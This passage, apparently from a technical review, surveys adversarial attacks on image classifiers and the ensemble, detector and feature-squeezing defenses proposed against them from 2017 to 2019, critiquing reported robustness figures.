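A class needs votes from four of the seven networks to win. Because there are so few classes, some specialists are trained on a single class and always vote for it. An ordinary cat photograph gets four votes for cat, from the generalist and the {cat}, {cat, ship} and {cat, dog} specialists. The average probability these four assign to cat is close to 1.

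An attacker might alter the photograph so that the generalist votes for dog. The {dog} specialist votes for dog as always, and the {dog, ship} specialist, which never saw a cat in training, probably does too. If the {cat, dog} specialist still votes for cat, then cat and dog have three votes each and ship has one. No class has four, so the ensemble averages the outputs of all seven networks. The highest probability is about 3/7, or 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects the image. But if the attacker also fools the {cat, dog} specialist, dog gets four votes and the ensemble is confidently wrong, because the rule ignores the two specialists that still vote for cat.

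The attacker therefore needs to make only the $K+1$ networks trained on the target class predict it. Some of those networks weren't trained on the true class, so they can't vote for it.

A threshold of 0.5 tests for unanimity among these networks. If a class gets fewer than $K+1$ votes, at least one network that has learned it votes for another class, and so gives the original class a probability of at most 0.5. The other $K$ networks that have learned it give it at most 1, and the remaining $K$ give it 0. The average is then at most $(K+0.5)/(2K+1)$, which equals 0.5.

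Abbasi and Gagné compared the specialist ensemble with a single network and with an ensemble of five ordinary networks. They used three attacks, which were FGSM, DeepFool (which repeatedly approximates the network by a linear model to find a nearby decision boundary), and the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the specialist ensemble had a confidence below 0.5 on most of the adversarial examples it misclassified, while the other two systems had higher confidence on their errors. However, the specialist ensemble also had lower confidence on some clean CIFAR-10 images.

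However, they made all these test examples on a separate network that was not part of any of the three systems. The experiment measured how well the specialists handle transferred examples, but it did not test attacks that target the specialists directly.

### An attack on every relevant member

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They used only adaptive attacks against three combined defenses. Abbasi and Gagné had tested one of these, specialists+1, only against static attacks.

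For each image they chose a target class $t$ at random and minimized

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j\,:\,t \in U_j} J\big(F_j(x'),\,t\big),$$

where $F_j$ is a member network, $J$ is a penalty that falls as the network comes to favor $t$, and the sum includes the generalist. On MNIST the sum has 11 terms. The vote itself has no useful gradient, but this attack doesn't need one. Once every network in the sum prefers $t$, the vote is unanimous.

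The attack succeeded on every MNIST image tested, with a mean ℓ2 distortion of 2.50. The June 2017 preprint reports this as 81.2% more than for a single network, but that comparison looks wrong. The percentage matches an increase from 1.38 to 2.50, and 1.38 is the preprint's figure for an untargeted attack on an undefended MNIST network in a different experiment. The 2.50 figure is for an attack aimed at a randomly chosen class, which usually takes a larger change than reaching the nearest wrong class, so some of the increase probably comes from the targeting.

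In the version they published later that year, He and colleagues used a stricter test, keeping only adversarial examples on which the ensemble was more confident than it was on the average clean image (0.9997). For a fairer comparison, they also ran a targeted attack on a single generalist, with a similar confidence requirement. The attack again succeeded on every image. The mean distortion was 3.87 for the ensemble and 3.65 for the single network, so the 20 additional networks increased it by only 6%.

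Thirty-three of the images had a target class that FGSM often produces from the true class, which is the kind of mistake the specialists were meant to catch. The mean distortion for these images was only 3.06. He et al. took this as a further weakness, but such pairs of classes are probably closer together to begin with, and there is no figure for a single network on the same images to compare it with.

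On MNIST, an ℓ2 distance of 3.87 is equivalent to turning 15 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, judged that people begin to notice the manipulation at around 3.81. Fooling a single network at that confidence takes almost the same distortion, so the specialists add little robustness. He and colleagues did not attack the CIFAR-10 version, because its networks were so inaccurate that the ensemble had low confidence even on clean images.

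### The 2020 version of the specialists

In *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble of Specialized Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) reused the design but changed the first subset for each class to contain every class with an above-average share of its FGSM mistakes. They also proved that when no class wins, the ensemble's confidence is at most $0.5 + 1/(2M)$ for $M$ members, provided the members are nearly certain of their votes. This let them fix the threshold at 0.5 for every dataset.

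They argued that an attacker who doesn't know about the ensemble can't fool all the members that have learned the true class into choosing the same wrong class, because some of those members never learned the wrong class. That is correct, but the wrong class can still win with the votes of the networks that have learned it, as dog did in the example above.

This time they also ran white-box attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, meaning that the system misclassified the example with confidence above its rejection threshold (0.9 for the two ordinary systems and 0.5 for the specialists).

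| Attack | MNIST, one network | MNIST, five ordinary networks | MNIST, specialists | CIFAR-10, one network | CIFAR-10, five ordinary networks | CIFAR-10, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 steps | 89.9 | 71.6 | 45.2 | 86.2 | 42.7 | 34.1 |
| Targeted FGSM, 2 steps | 66.2 | 50.6 | 27.4 | 81.4 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| Iterated FGSM, 10 steps | 66.8 | 48.6 | 13.6 | 93.9 | 45.8 | 34.2 |

The specialists did best in every row, but the attacks were weak. On MNIST, ten-step attacks did worse than two-step attacks, even against a single undefended network, perhaps because two steps of 0.2 allow a larger total change than ten steps of 0.02. The attacks also followed the gradient of whichever average the voting rule was using. The untargeted attacks therefore pushed the image away from its true class but, unlike the summed loss, did not push all the relevant networks toward the same wrong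 class. The ordinary ensemble also had only five members, while the specialist ensemble had as many as 21.

Abbasi and colleagues tried a Carlini-Wagner attack, but they ran it on a second specialists ensemble and then gave the resulting images to the first, so this was another test of transfer. The first ensemble rejected 74% of the images and confidently misclassified the other 26%, although some of the misclassified images were so distorted that a person might misread them too. The 2017 attack, which optimized directly against the ensemble and never failed, is much better evidence about white-box security than any of the 2020 results.

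### Feature squeezing

Warren He and colleagues also attacked a defense that combines several versions of the image instead of several networks. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) run one network on the original image and on "squeezed" copies that contain less detail. One squeezer rounds pixel values to fewer levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. For photographs, Xu and colleagues add a third squeezer that averages similar patches of the image.

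If $p(x)$ is the vector of softmax probabilities and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are the squeezers, the detector computes

$$s(x) = \max_j \big\|p(x) - p(q_j(x))\big\|_1,$$

where the norm is the sum of the absolute differences. The score is 0 if squeezing changes nothing and 2 if the network switches with certainty from one class to another. Xu and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean images used to choose it exceeded it.

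Against eleven static attacks, the detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It did worst against the crudest attacks, catching only 21% of FGSM examples and 55% of BIM examples on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected this was because FGSM and BIM make larger changes, while the detector's squeezers are best at removing small ones.

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) evaded the feature-squeezing detector by increasing the strength of standard attacks that took no account of the defense. With the confidence setting $\kappa = 10$ that Xu and colleagues had used, an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack got past the CIFAR-10 detector on 32 of 100 images. It succeeded on 96 at $\kappa = 50$ and on all 100 at $\kappa = 70$. The stronger attacks made larger changes to the images, with the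 mean ℓ2 length of the perturbation rising from 0.27 to 1.42 and then 2.83.

The adaptive attack by He and colleagues had managed with less on CIFAR-10, though against a somewhat different detector without the patch-averaging squeezer. They first attacked each squeezer by itself, so that the attack had to fool the network after squeezing, and then the combined detector. Their untargeted attack succeeded on every image in all the cases below, with these mean ℓ2 distortions:

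| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, combined in a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Rounding has no useful gradient, so He et al. optimized against the network without the rounding step, starting from several random points, and checked whether each intermediate image still fooled the network once rounded. Against the combined detector, they followed the gradients for both the original and the smoothed image and kept only results that scored below the threshold of 0.3076.

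In the CIFAR-10 column, beating the combined detector took less distortion than beating rounding alone, which seems contradictory. To pass the detector, an image must get nearly the same probabilities from the network before and after rounding. If the network confidently misclassifies the unrounded image, it will almost always misclassify the rounded copy too. Nearly every image that beats the combined detector therefore also beats rounding alone, so the smallest distortion that defeats rounding can't be much more than 0.601. The attack on rounding evidently missed the closest adversarial examples, perhaps because it had no gradient to follow through the rounding step. All the distances in the table are upper bounds on the distortion an attacker needs, and a better attack could lower any of them.

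The combined defense clearly failed on CIFAR-10, where the distortion of 0.601 is a root-mean-square change of less than 3 levels out of 255. The MNIST result is less clear, and Xu and colleagues disputed it. They reran the attack on their own network with a much stricter threshold of 0.0029, and the success rate fell to 68% for untargeted attacks and to 44% or 24% for targeted ones, depending on the target. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit and often produced images that people would find suspicious. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of images and the targeted ones on none.

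Rounding to one bit should give some real protection on MNIST, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A change of 0.3 doesn't carry them across the cutoff of 0.5, so rounding undoes it. But clipping a perturbation that an attack found without a limit is likely to ruin it, so an attack that respected the limit from the start might do much better than 1%. Photographs have few pixels that far from a cutoff, and Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

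Choosing the cutoff between black and white at random lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%, but an attack designed to work at three different cutoffs raised it to 46.5%, with larger distortions.

### Three detectors at once

The squeezers and the specialists were designed to work together. For their third test, He and colleagues combined three existing detectors that had no such connection, all attached to one CIFAR-10 classifier:

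- Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network trained to tell clean images from adversarial examples.
- Metzen and colleagues' detector is similar, but takes its input from the classifier's inner layers.
- Feinman and colleagues' detector measures how closely the classifier's last hidden layer resembles its values on training images of the predicted class.

The system rejects an image if any detector flags it. The combined output is $D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$, where $D_j(x)$ is the output of detector $j$ and positive values mean "adversarial".

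The attack uses a construction from Carlini and Wagner, who had broken ten individual detectors a month earlier. They merge a classifier with $N$ classes and its detector into one classifier with $N+1$ classes, where the extra class means "adversarial". The merged classifier keeps the original logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and adds one more:

$$z_{N+1}(x) = \big(1 + D(x)\big)\,\max_{1 \le k \le N} z_k(x).$$

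Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 10. If $D(x) = 0.5$, the extra logit is 15 and the merged classifier picks "adversarial". If $D(x) = -0.5$, the extra logit is 5 and the ordinary prediction stands. This assumes the largest logit is positive. The attacker can then run an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on the merged classifier with any wrong class except $N+1$ as the target, and every success fools the classifier and evades all three detectors. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula for the extra logit because it keeps the loss roughly linear. If the loss varied by several orders of magnitude, no single constant $c$ would balance it well against the size of the change to the input.

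The mean ℓ2 distortion rose from 0.11 for the undefended classifier to 0.18 with all three detectors, an increase of about 60%. He and colleagues judged the changes still imperceptible. This is plausible, since a distortion of 0.18 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of less than one level out of 255.

Still, the combination may have done more than its best component. In Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 tests, Metzen's detector had raised the required distortion by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, and Gong's by less than 5%. Feinman's detector was useless there, because it scored 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical than the original images. The experiments had different baselines, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But they don't fit well with the claim by He and colleagues that evading the ensemble takes nearly as little distortion as evading its strongest detector. More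 importantly, the required distortion was still tiny even after the ensemble raised it by 60%.

He and colleagues suspected that transfer between detectors made the attack easier. To check, they made adversarial examples against each detector separately and tested them on the other two:

| Examples made against | Evade Gong | Evade Metzen | Evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
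| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The 96% and 92% figures are weak evidence of shared weaknesses because Feinman's detector works so poorly on CIFAR-10. About half of the examples transferred between the two better detectors, which is substantial, but a defender who combined them would have stopped the other half if the attacker had optimized against only one. Transfer alone therefore can't explain why the attack on the combination always succeeded, which also depended on optimizing against all three detectors together.

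The published version is rightly more cautious about this. It offers transfer as one possible reason and concludes that combining weak defenses does not "automatically" improve robustness, whereas the preprint said that it does not significantly improve robustness.

### Training members to disagree

Later in 2017, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, proposed to create disagreement during training. Their members learn to classify clean images correctly while disagreeing about images with random noise added. For $M$ members with softmax outputs $p^{(m)}$, a clean image $x$ and a noisy copy $\tilde{x}$, the training loss is

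$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \log p^{(m)}_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \binom{M}{2}^{-1} \sum_{m<n} p^{(m)}(\tilde{x})^\top p^{(n)}(\tilde{x}).$$

The second term is large when two members put their probability on the same class, even if that class is correct. To classify an image, the ensemble has each member rank the classes from 0 upward, then adds up the ranks for each class. It rejects the image if the lowest total is too high.

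The reasoning is that ensemble members that disagree about noisy images should also disagree about adversarial examples, because both are outside the training distribution. But random noise rarely produces the exceptional inputs that an attacker searches for.

To their credit, Bagnall and colleagues attacked their own defense adaptively, using a version of BIM that raised both the classification error and the members' agreement. When the attack used the best balance they reported between these two goals, an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks detected only 27% of the resulting images and correctly classified 32% of those it accepted. About half of the images were therefore both accepted and misclassified. A white-box DeepFool attack that ignored the detector did nearly as well, with a mean ℓ2 distortion of just 0.03. The ensemble also rejected 39% of images with mild random noise, so it would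 be troublesome to use even without an attacker.

### What the option to reject is worth

All these systems rely on the assumption that rejecting an image is much easier than classifying it correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be. If a system classifies a clean image $x$ correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then one can build a classifier that never rejects and is correct everywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.

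The construction takes an image $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ and runs the original system on it. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the construction searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image that the system accepts, and outputs that image's label. Such an image exists because $x$ itself is one. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so the system labels it correctly.

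The search is far too slow to be practical for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular detector fails. But it lets researchers compare a detector's claimed robustness with that of ordinary classifiers, which has been studied more. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than any known at the time. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose ImageNet results implied a classifier with at least 67% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 54% for the adversarially trained classifier he used for comparison. Its inventors had probably overestimated how well it worked because they tested it with static attacks, though the results could also have meant an unrecognized breakthrough in classification.

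The theorem applies to any system that can reject inputs, including an ensemble that rejects when its members disagree. Tramèr thought it likely, but could not prove, that slow classifiers are no more robust than fast ones. If that is true, allowing a defense to reject inputs can at most double the size of the perturbations it can withstand.

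## Ensembles against attackers who cannot see the model, 2017 to 2019

The attacks that broke the specialists and the combined detectors required full knowledge of every member. Other researchers pursued the easier goal of resisting attackers with no access to the model. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, called this a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed systems. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training procedure but not the weights, and can't send the network images to see how it responds. The attacker can only craft adversarial examples on a surrogate, a network of their own, and rely on them to transfer to the target.

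Both sides used ensembles. Defenders used several networks to generate training examples, and attackers used several networks as surrogates.

### How single-step adversarial training goes wrong

Adversarial training with PGD took a great deal of computation on ImageNet, so Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained an Inception v3 network with a single-step attack instead. The attack is a variant of FGSM that moves the image toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. The trained network resisted single-step attacks but not iterated ones. Iterated attacks rarely transferred between networks, so Kurakin and his colleagues expected the network to be safe from attackers without access to it.

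Tramèr and colleagues found that it was not. With FGSM as the example, single-step adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)\Big].$$

The weights $\theta$ determine both the loss and the perturbation, so training can lower the loss either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface near each image so that the gradient there points in a direction useless to the attack. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. It is an unintended form of gradient masking, in which the perturbed training examples become harmless but the network stays vulnerable to better attacks.

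Several measurements suggest that this happened to the Inception v3 network. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterated attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and iterated perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The adversarially trained network's average gradient norm was 0.17, higher than the ordinary network's 0.10, so its loss surface was sharply curved rather than flat.

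The adversarially trained network made more errors on examples transferred from another model than on those from a white-box single-step attack. When each pixel could change by up to 16 of 256 levels, the white-box attack produced an error rate of 26.6%, while examples transferred from an undefended Inception v4 produced 36.3%, even though that attack required no access to the defended network.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a way to fix the single-step white-box attack with little extra computation. Their version first moves every pixel value by half the budget in a random direction, then computes the gradient at the new point and takes a normal single step with the other half. This raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that used a gradient for both steps reached only 58.3%, so the network's gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction.

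### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

Ensemble adversarial training computes some of a network's adversarial training examples on other networks. The trainer starts with a few networks that are already trained and keeps their weights fixed, so training can't weaken the examples computed on them. For each batch of images, the trainer picks either one of these fixed networks or the network in training, computes single-step adversarial examples on it, and replaces half of the batch with them. The trainer discards the fixed networks at the end, so the deployed model is a single network rather than an ensemble.

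To test resistance to transferred attacks, Tramèr and colleagues used three other ImageNet networks as surrogates. They ran five attacks, including FGSM, BIM and PGD, on each surrogate and on all three together, for a total of 20 attacks. The table gives error rates in percent, and the last column is for the most damaging of the 20.

| Network | Training | Clean images | White-box, single step | Worst transferred attack |
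|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | Single-step adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarial, two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarial, three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Single-step adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
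| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble adversarial, two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The method worked well against transferred attacks, the worst of which raised the error rate of Inception ResNet v2 by less than 7 percentage points. Adding a third fixed network barely helped, lowering the worst error rate of Inception v3 from 34.0% to 33.4%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network during training, and that the variety of the examples matters much less.

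The method did not work against white-box attacks. Both versions of Inception v3 trained this way were more vulnerable to the single-step attack than the one trained only on its own examples, because their training included fewer such examples. Error rates were about as high as before under the randomized single-step attack and iterated attacks. Tramèr and colleagues accepted this, arguing that these attacks threaten a hidden network only if they transfer.

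They also proved a bound on the error rate under future attacks, using results on training with data from several sources. The bound is useful only if the new attack is not too different from those used in training. In their tests, the iterated attacks transferred less well than FGSM, and combining the three surrogates gave no stronger attack than using them separately, though both findings soon changed.

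### One perturbation against many surrogates

Attackers had a head start here, because Liu and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that examples made on four ImageNet networks nearly always fool a fifth. Their harder test was a targeted attack on the fifth network, with target class $t$. With surrogates $k = 1, \dots, K$ and weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to 1, they minimized

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\, p^{(k)}_t(x')\Big) + \lambda\, d(x,x'),$$

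where $d$ is the root-mean-square change. Examples made on a single network almost never carried the target class over to another, with a success rate of at most 4%. Examples made on four networks did so on 11% of images for GoogLeNet, 24% for VGG-16 and 38% to 46% for three ResNets. The ResNet figures flatter the method, since two other ResNets were always among the surrogates. The changes were also large, at about 30 levels out of 255.

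Liu and colleagues then sent images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. They subjectively judged Clarifai's labels to be close to the target for 18% of the images made on four surrogates and 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

An adversarial example that fools several networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen, because it has to exploit weaknesses the networks share. A perturbation optimized on one surrogate exploits whatever raises that network's loss, including quirks no other network shares. In Liu and colleagues' plot of decision boundaries around one image, only VGG-16 had a small hole inside the region of correct classifications. An adversarial example in that hole fools only VGG-16, so an attacker who has to fool four networks at once cannot use it.

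The linear model used earlier for averaging defenses gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose that the gradients of $K$ surrogates and of the unseen network all have length 1, and that every pair has cosine similarity $\rho$. The cosine between the averaged surrogate gradient and the unseen one is then

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}.$$

Averaging $K$ linear members increases the change needed to fool them by the same square-root factor. For $\rho = 0.25$ and four surrogates, this factor is 1.5, so the attacker needs a change only two thirds as large as with one surrogate. The model must be incomplete for ImageNet, where different networks' gradients are nearly orthogonal but their decision boundaries still align.

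Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared the search for a transferable example to training a network. The surrogates play the part of the training data, and an unseen network plays the part of the test data. In these terms FGSM underfits, because one step is too crude, while BIM overfits the surrogate. Momentum, a standard aid in training, might then help the attack too. Their version of BIM accumulates gradients over the steps:

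$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_k,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1}).$$

With $\mu = 1$, the setting they used, $g$ is the sum of all the gradients so far, each scaled to the same size. A direction that helps at only one point on the path has little effect on the sum. They made examples on Inception v3, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels, and tested them on Inception v4. FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of images, BIM on 22.8% and the momentum attack on 48.8%.

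Adding surrogate networks helped attackers more. Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on three surrogates and tested them on a different network, Inception v3. The examples fooled it on 87.9% of images when the team averaged the surrogates' logits, 83.3% when they averaged probabilities and 81.9% when they averaged losses.

They then attacked the three networks that Tramèr and colleagues had produced by ensemble adversarial training. They targeted each in turn, using the other two and four ordinary networks as surrogates. Of the images that the networks had classified correctly beforehand, the attack fooled the two Inception v3 networks on 37.6% and 40.3%, and the Inception ResNet v2 network on 23.3%. By roughly the same measure, the most successful transferred attacks in the original tests had fooled the three networks on about 14%, 12% and 9%.

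### The 2017 competition

Google Brain organized a public contest between attacks and defenses for NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and the leading entries. Teams submitted programs in three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. Attack programs received images but had no access to the defenses, so they had to rely on transfer. The final round used 5,000 secret ImageNet-style images in batches of 100. For each batch, the organizers randomly chose an ℓ∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255 and clipped any change that exceeded it. Each program had 500 seconds per batch.

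The organizers ran every attack against every defense. If $A$ is the set of attacks and $N$ the number of images, the score of a defense $d$ was

$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(x_k)) = y_k\,\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the defense classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 if not. Attacks scored in the same way for the errors they caused. The score is an average over all 156 attacks, weak ones included, so it can be far higher than robust accuracy. After the contest, the organizers also computed each defense's accuracy under the one attack that hurt it most.

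Leading attacks relied heavily on surrogate ensembles. Dong and colleagues won both attack tracks with the momentum method. Their untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained, and scored 78.2%, against 34.6% for the organizers' FGSM baseline. Sangxia Huang came second with 77.7%, using an ensemble of networks and small random distortions of the image at each step. Huang noticed that ordinary networks were fooled within three or four steps and contributed little after that, so the later steps dropped them and concentrated on the harder ones. The third-place team in the targeted track similarly ignored any network whose loss was already low enough. Leaving out networks that are already fooled avoids a problem that probably weakened the averaged-gradient attack of Strauss and colleagues.

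Targeted attacks were much less successful. The best scored 40.2%, and every attack failed against at least one defense, never producing the target class.

The defenses used ensembles in more varied ways. The winning team, which shared members with the winners of the attack tracks, put a denoising network in front of a classifier. They trained the denoiser on 20,000 images perturbed by attacks on many networks and on ensembles of them, minimizing the difference between the classifier's high-level features for the denoised image and for the clean one. The second-place team used an Inception ResNet v2 network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with ensemble adversarial training and released. They averaged its predictions over 30 randomly resized and padded copies of each image. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth, smoothed each image with a median filter and averaged the predictions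 of several adversarially trained networks.

| Final rank (of 107) | Defense | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy under its worst attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoiser | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, released network | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 4 | Median filter, several adversarially trained networks | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 24 | Random perturbation, released network | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | Released network alone | 77.3 | 1.9 |

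Berdibekov's own tests suggest that averaging the networks did not account for the fourth-place entry's success. On examples made with seven ordinary networks, an average of four adversarially trained networks had an error rate of 28.8% without the filter, while the best of the four had 23.8% by itself. Against a stronger attack, whose surrogates included adversarially trained networks, the averaged ensemble's error rate was 99.4% without the filter and 43.1% with it. That attack took no account of the filter, so the 43.1% figure is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who expects one.

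Ranking the entries by the worst-case column changes their order a great deal. At least one attack reduced the winning denoiser to 11.8% accuracy, and no entry had a worst case above 53.6%. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that the entry with the best worst case was built on their network. But the same network without the entry's random perturbation had a worst case of 1.9%, so the perturbation must account for nearly all of the difference. The contest's attacks were not designed around that perturbation.

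### Attacks that beat the winning defenses

Three of the four researchers who later defeated the winning team's denoiser, including Dong, had been on that team. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) first asked why defended networks resist transferred examples. They plotted which parts of an image most influenced each network's prediction. Ordinary networks relied on similar regions, but defended networks relied on different ones. A perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary network's regions would therefore miss those that a defended network relied on.

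Their remedy was to make the perturbation less dependent on exact position. The attacker looks for one that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L\big(T_{ij}(x'),\,y\big),$$

where $T_{ij}$ shifts the image by $i$ pixels horizontally and $j$ vertically, and the weights $w_{ij}$ favor small shifts. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow. But a convolutional network has nearly the same gradient on an image and on a slightly shifted copy, so the attacker can compute one gradient and blur it with the weights as a filter. The blurring adds almost no cost and fits into any gradient attack. Dong and colleagues used a 15 by 15 filter, which covers shifts of up to 7 pixels each way.

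The adversarial examples were made by averaging the logits of four ordinary ImageNet networks, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels, and were then tested on eight defenses. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent. The "diverse inputs" attack randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, much as the runner-up defense does before classifying.

| Attack on four ordinary surrogates | Ensemble adversarial training (Inception ResNet v2) | Denoiser (1st place) | Random resizing (2nd place) | 3rd place | Average of all eight |
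|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.4 | 4.9 | 13.8 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| Momentum | 32.8 | 38.6 | 32.8 | 43.9 | 45.6 |
| Diverse inputs | 45.9 | 57.7 | 51.7 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Diverse inputs, blurred gradient | 78.0 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 82.0 |

None of the surrogates had any defense, so the attacker did not need to know how the targets worked. The strongest attack succeeded on an average of 82% of images when it used all four surrogates, but only 41% to 61% when it used one, depending on the surrogate.

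A defense that averaged 95% accuracy over the contest's attacks and then failed on 83% of images had mostly faced weak attacks in the contest. The budget of 16 levels accounts for some of the drop, since it was the largest of the four used in the contest. It is also four times the ImageNet budget that RobustBench later adopted.

Surrogate attacks continued to improve. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average success rate above 98.6% over seven networks. Four of these were the surrogates, but even if the attack always succeeded on those, its average success rate on the three unseen networks must have been at least 96%. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) adjusts each surrogate's weight instead of weighting them equally, and reports an average gain on CIFAR-10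 of more than 15% over an earlier ensemble attack.

### How much protection secrecy gave

In the contest's first development round, while the released network's weights were still secret, it came first of 70 defenses with 95.3% accuracy, close to its 97.9% on clean images. The second-best defense had 89.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then published the weights, and attackers added the network to their surrogates. In the final round it averaged 77.3%, and at least one attack cut its accuracy to 1.9%. The images had also changed and the attacks had improved, so publication may not explain the whole fall in the average. But 1.9% is what one would expect from a white-box attack on a network that had never resisted one.

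Ensemble adversarial training reduced the gradient masking that had made the earlier network look safe. A single-step attack on the new Inception v3 networks reached 13% to 18% of the iterated attack's loss, up from 7% on the earlier network. The new networks also resisted the transferred attacks of 2017 much better than their predecessors did. Kurakin and colleagues took the contest's high average scores as a sign that practical systems might be reasonably robust when attackers can't see the model. The 2019 results make that hard to accept for these defenses, since the attacks that broke them needed only public networks.

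Low transfer rates mainly reflect how good current transfer attacks are, and they give no lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This also limits the value of transfer tests between members of an ensemble. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) used such tests and found that its training method reduced transfer between members.

The contest did not let attackers query the model, but many real services do. Tramèr and colleagues noted that if a service returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. The attacker could then run the randomized single-step attack, which ensemble adversarial training does not stop.

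## Randomized defenses and obfuscated gradients, 2018

Some researchers claimed only black-box security, but others still claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the model. By 2018 they usually supported these claims by testing against iterated attacks such as PGD. Athalye and colleagues checked nine such defenses, all from papers accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees, as well as ensemble adversarial training, whose inventors claimed only black-box security. They attacked each defense on a dataset and at a perturbation budget that its inventors had used. The attacker knew how a defense made its random choices, but not their outcomes.

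Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradients that were useless to standard attacks. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Gradient masking can arise by accident in training, as it did with single-step adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defense's design, and distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defense includes a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative. Numerical errors can have the same effect.
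- Stochastic gradients vary from one evaluation to the next because the defense makes random choices.
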